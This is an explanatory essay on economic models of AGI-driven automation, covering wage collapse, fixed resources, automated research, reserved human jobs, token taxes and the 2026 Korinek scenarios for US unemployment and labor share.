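In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations for AI. The median respondent thought that by 2030 AI would do six of eight listed cognitive tasks as well as a skilled professional. For the hardest task, making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, 39 percent expected AI to be capable of it by 2030 and 40 percent said it never would be. The survey didn't ask when AI would be able to do everything people can do.

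The model assumes that firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it, but adoption takes time, so even an accurate date for AGI wouldn't be the date of full automation. The median respondent expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of the work it could do in 2030. Korinek also wrote in his 2024 paper that robots able to do any human task would probably take longer than five years. The five-year scenario is therefore more plausible for AI that can do all cognitive work than for automation of the whole economy.

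The economy has not followed the five-year path since the paper appeared. If that path had begun in March 2024, machines would have been able to do 80 percent of tasks by September 2026. Wages would have fallen by 57 percent with fixed capital, and by more than a third even if the capital stock had grown by 30 percent. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues wrote that AI's effects on the labor market had so far been relatively muted in the macroeconomic data.

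The 20-year path is harder to rule out from wages alone, because modest investment would keep them roughly level at first. Output would give an earlier signal, because automation at that pace would add more than 4 percent a year to output from the beginning, even without new investment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the American economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, with 60 percent of income going to labor. They put the fastest growth of the 1990s boom at 4.7 percent, in 1999.

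## What happens when the model's assumptions are relaxed

In the four scenarios, people can build machines without limit, productivity never changes, every worker has the same skills, and any machine can switch to any automated task. Korinek and Suh drop these assumptions one at a time. Adding a resource in fixed supply makes wages collapse even when some tasks always remain for people. Automating research lets wages grow again after a collapse.

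### A resource that nobody can make more of

Land, minerals and sunlight don't count as capital, because people can't produce more of them. Korinek and Suh add a fixed quantity M of such a resource to the production function:

Y = A X^α M^(1−α)

Here X is the combined amount of all tasks, and 1 − α is the share of income that goes to the owners of the resource. In the paper's illustration, this share is 10 percent.

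When production also requires a factor in fixed supply, such as minerals or energy, the return on capital falls as the capital stock grows. Once the return reaches ρ + δ, or 0.14, the household stops adding capital, so the stock levels off at K* while automation continues. When the automated share of tasks passes K*/(K* + L), labor is no longer scarce and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. Output stagnates and the wage ends at 0.14, compared with 0.50 after a collapse in the baseline model.

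This happens no matter how thick the tail of hard tasks is. In the simulation, which uses the same pattern of automation as the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labor loses its scarcity after 25.

Those dates can't come from the business-as-usual numbers alone. If machines took over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, they could do 69 percent of all tasks after 25 years. Labor would no longer be scarce by then only if the capital stock had halved to 2.3 units. With M set to 1 and the other values unchanged, capital would grow instead, and labor would stay scarce for centuries. The simulation must use other values, such as a much scarcer resource or faster automation.

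The level at which capital stops growing also depends heavily on the resource's share of income. With M at 1, that level is about 118,000 units if the share is 10 percent, 189 units if 20 percent, and 20 units if 30 percent. The collapse is certain in this version of the model, but it could be decades or many centuries away.

Restrepo is more optimistic about fixed resources. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total of wages and income from such resources would still rise. That helps workers only if they own some of the resources.

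### Automating research

The baseline model holds productivity, A, at 0.5. In the second extension, research raises it, and machines can do a growing share Γ of research tasks. The yearly addition to productivity is proportional to

A^θ × K_A^Γ × L_A^(1−Γ)

where K_A and L_A are the machines and people doing research. The parameter θ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. At θ = 0 they make no difference, and a negative θ means that ideas get harder to find.

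Higher productivity raises output, part of the extra output becomes new capital, and some of that capital does more research. A 1 percent rise in A eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1 − Φ) percent, and so raises research input by Γ/(1 − Φ) percent. Keeping productivity growth steady takes only 1 − θ percent more research input for each 1 percent rise in A. Growth therefore keeps accelerating if

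Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

Output becomes infinite in finite time if machines can do enough of both production and research. If they can do half of all research tasks and θ is 0, they must also do more than half of production tasks. If θ is −2, they must do more than 83 percent. As the automated share of production, Φ, approaches 1, even a small automated share of research is enough. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, output becomes infinite shortly after year 10.

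When productivity, A, grows, wages rise too, because a production worker always earns at least A. Automation can still push the wage down to A, but from then on the wage grows with productivity. Labor's share of income keeps falling.

The condition depends on an elasticity of substitution in production of 1, which Korinek and Suh assume only in this part of the paper, to simplify the mathematics. Human-only tasks hold back output less at this value than at 0.5. If those tasks were complements and their share stayed fixed, more capital could raise output only up to a limit. A 1 percent rise in A would then raise capital by only 1 percent, and explosive growth would require Γ to exceed 1 − θ. With Γ at 0.5 and θ at 0, no level of automation short of 100 percent would be enough. Continued automation can raise the limit on output, but then the speed of automation matters again.

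In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all scientific work and growth still doesn't explode. Compute grows at a given rate g, and output grows at

g × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 10 percent a year and β is 2, output grows by 15 percent and wages by 5 percent. Better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, but it doesn't make the stock of compute grow faster. If part of output paid for additional compute, as it pays for capital in Korinek and Suh's model, growth would explode here too. The two models therefore disagree about whether a richer economy can build computers faster, and much less about what automated research does.

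Korinek and Suh think that fixed resources would probably limit both production and research in the end. They don't model the two forces together, so the paper leaves open how far productivity and wages would rise before those limits took effect.

### Keeping work for people

Korinek and Juelfs earlier used the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society reserves for people even though machines could do it. Korinek and Suh represent this choice with a second distribution, Ψ, the share of tasks that society allows machines to do. Ψ cannot exceed Φ, the share that machines can do. If enough tasks stay reserved for people, labor stays scarce and wages can keep growing.

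These reservations may not last. If AI judges were much fairer than human ones, leaving cases to people would be hard to defend. Robots might also become indistinguishable from people. Korinek and Suh mention a robot priest that makes deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" also considers a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Its target is for machines to take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. In the 20-year scenario, technology is behind that path at first and overtakes it in year 14, when about 12 percent of tasks are still left to people. From then on, the government holds automation back. In year 20, when machines could do everything, the government still reserves about 6.5 percent of tasks for people, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing.

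The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but the loss eventually approaches all of the output that the economy could have produced. This loss is relative to an economy that grows by 18 percent a year, and the slower economy also becomes very rich. Still, the model's single household would only lose output under the policy, which makes sense only if many workers own little capital and the government can't or won't redistribute income to them.

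A government could also use taxes to slow automation. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, has suggested taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process, to discourage excessive adoption. 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, reports that McCrory compared the idea to taxes on carbon and tobacco. At the calibrated starting point of Korinek and Suh's model, a unit of work costs 0.16 if a machine does it and 1.40 if a person does, so the tax would have to make machine work almost nine times as expensive to keep people doing a task.

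### Unequal workers and inflexible machines

In the baseline model, a worker who loses one task can move to any other. In the fourth extension, each worker has a skill level, defined as the most complex task they can do. Once machines pass that level, they can do every task the worker can, so the worker competes with them directly. Workers whose skills are still above that of machines become scarcer and earn more. If human skill has no upper limit, a shrinking group earns ever-higher wages while almost everyone else earns no more than a machine.

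Suppose that machines can do 60.8 percent of tasks, as at the calibrated starting point, and that 30 percent of workers can do only those tasks. These workers earn 0.09 each, while the other 70 percent earn 1.80, up from 1.40 when all workers are equally skilled. Korinek and Suh put the displaced workers' wage at A, or 0.50, but this is right only when automation is nearly complete. Before then, a unit of capital earns less than A, and so does a worker who can do only what capital does. The baseline model's wage floor doesn't protect these workers, because it depends on everyone being able to move to the remaining human tasks.

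The fifth extension drops the assumption that capital can move freely between tasks, because a factory machine, for example, can't become a data center. If a new AI system suddenly makes many tasks automatable, people have to keep doing them until firms have built enough compute. The table shows a case in which 10 percent of all tasks become automatable at once, starting from the calibrated economy and holding other capital fixed.

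| Stage | Compute | Wage | Return on compute | Return on older capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough, no compute yet | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| Compute has replaced all workers in the new tasks | 0.34 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.23 |
| Compute is as plentiful per task as older capital | 0.76 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Wages fall while compute pushes workers into the remaining human tasks. After that, more compute no longer displaces workers but makes their work more valuable, so wages recover. Compute earns unusually high returns at first, which attract investment until compute earns the same as other capital. Korinek and Suh note that this adjustment may take a long time. If automation is slow and steady, investment keeps pace and the distinction between compute and other capital makes no difference.

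### Physical work and other omissions

Korinek and Suh name several subjects for later research: the costs of moving workers and capital, innovation that responds to economic incentives, a fuller treatment of distribution, macroeconomic dynamics and policy, and a possible intelligence explosion.

An intelligence explosion would differ from the explosive growth in Korinek and Suh's research extension. In that extension, research makes production more efficient, but the automation index still rises at a fixed rate. In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up the development of better AI, so the index would rise faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. It also projects that AI will do most AI research and development within a few years. If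 so, the assumption of a fixed rate may be wrong for the period that the AGI scenarios cover.

In a footnote, Korinek and Suh also promise an extension that separates cognitive from physical tasks, but the March 2024 text doesn't contain one. Kording and Marinescu (2025) make a similar distinction in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper. Their intelligence sector covers work that people could do remotely, and their physical sector covers all work that must be done in person, including surgery and classroom teaching. In their model, AI can take over all intelligence work, while physical work continues to need people.

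The two sectors are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. Better lesson plans, for example, are of limited use without teachers and classrooms. A fixed amount of physical production therefore limits output however much AI there is, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation.

If the amount of AI capital stays fixed, automation first raises wages and then lowers them as workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI capital doubles every six months while machines take over all intelligence work within five years, wages rise and then level off. Wages don't fall even if AI capital doubles only every two years, unless AI can also substitute fairly easily for physical output.

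Kording and Marinescu chose two of their parameters to produce the rise and fall in wages, so it is an illustration. When physical production has a weight of 35 percent in output instead of 20, wages rise throughout. The more durable lesson is that physical work can support wages after AI has taken over all office work. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's collapse, which requires machines to do nearly all physical work too. It also makes progress in robotics and investment in ordinary machines and buildings important for wages in the meantime.

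### The 2026 scenarios for the American economy

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues, covers the years 2026 to 2030 rather than the distant end point. In it, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). AI can assist workers as well as replace them, and automation can create new tasks for people, which the 2024 model rules out.

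The model also includes unemployment. Workers who lose cognitive jobs mostly have to look for work in other occupations, where they are less likely to find it and where new positions take time to create. Cognitive wages adjust slowly, closing half of the gap to their market-clearing level each year. While wages are above that level, firms lay people off.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
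|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI performs or assists with | n/a | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | n/a | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | n/a | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | n/a | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | n/a | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | n/a | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
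| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | n/a | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

Total labor income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would be without AI. Workers would receive 60 percent of output without AI. In the extreme scenario, they receive 45 percent of an output that is 32 percent larger, which is about the same amount (0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60). The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but higher unemployment cancels nearly all of that gain. Capital income is 81 percent higher.

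Total earnings are stable, but their distribution among workers changes greatly. Earnings in cognitive occupations fall by 31 percent overall, and earnings in other occupations rise by nearly the same amount. Nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

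Whether cognitive workers lose mainly through lower wages or through unemployment depends on how fast wages adjust. If wages adjusted at once, the cognitive wage would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages closed a tenth of the gap to their fully adjusted level each year, the cognitive wage would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

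Even in the extreme scenario, automated research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because new ideas accumulate slowly and physical tasks hold research back. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and Korinek and colleagues call the result a likely lower bound. The small effect is therefore weak evidence against the explosive growth in the 2024 extension.

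Korinek and Suh also leave out recessions, falling consumer demand after layoffs, and advances in robotics. Brown (2026) adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centers, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Korinek told her that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains were growing.

In the extreme scenario, restoring the income of cognitive occupations would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent.

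In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) considers this too pessimistic, because much of the adjustment can happen as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. Governments could also tax consumption more and work less. He calculates that with a labor share of 45 percent, each dollar shifted from taxes on work to taxes on consumption would leave workers 55 cents better off. He notes that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and that Britain once spent roughly 5 percent of GDP compensating slaveowners.

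Both precedents are smaller than 9 percent, and neither lasted. Tabarrok also admits that retirement and new entrants would do little by 2030, so his case depends on a longer period. He ran the 2026 model over ten years and found that workers as a group would need a net transfer only in the modest scenario. But Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they don't model robots. Over ten years, robots could begin to take the physical jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.
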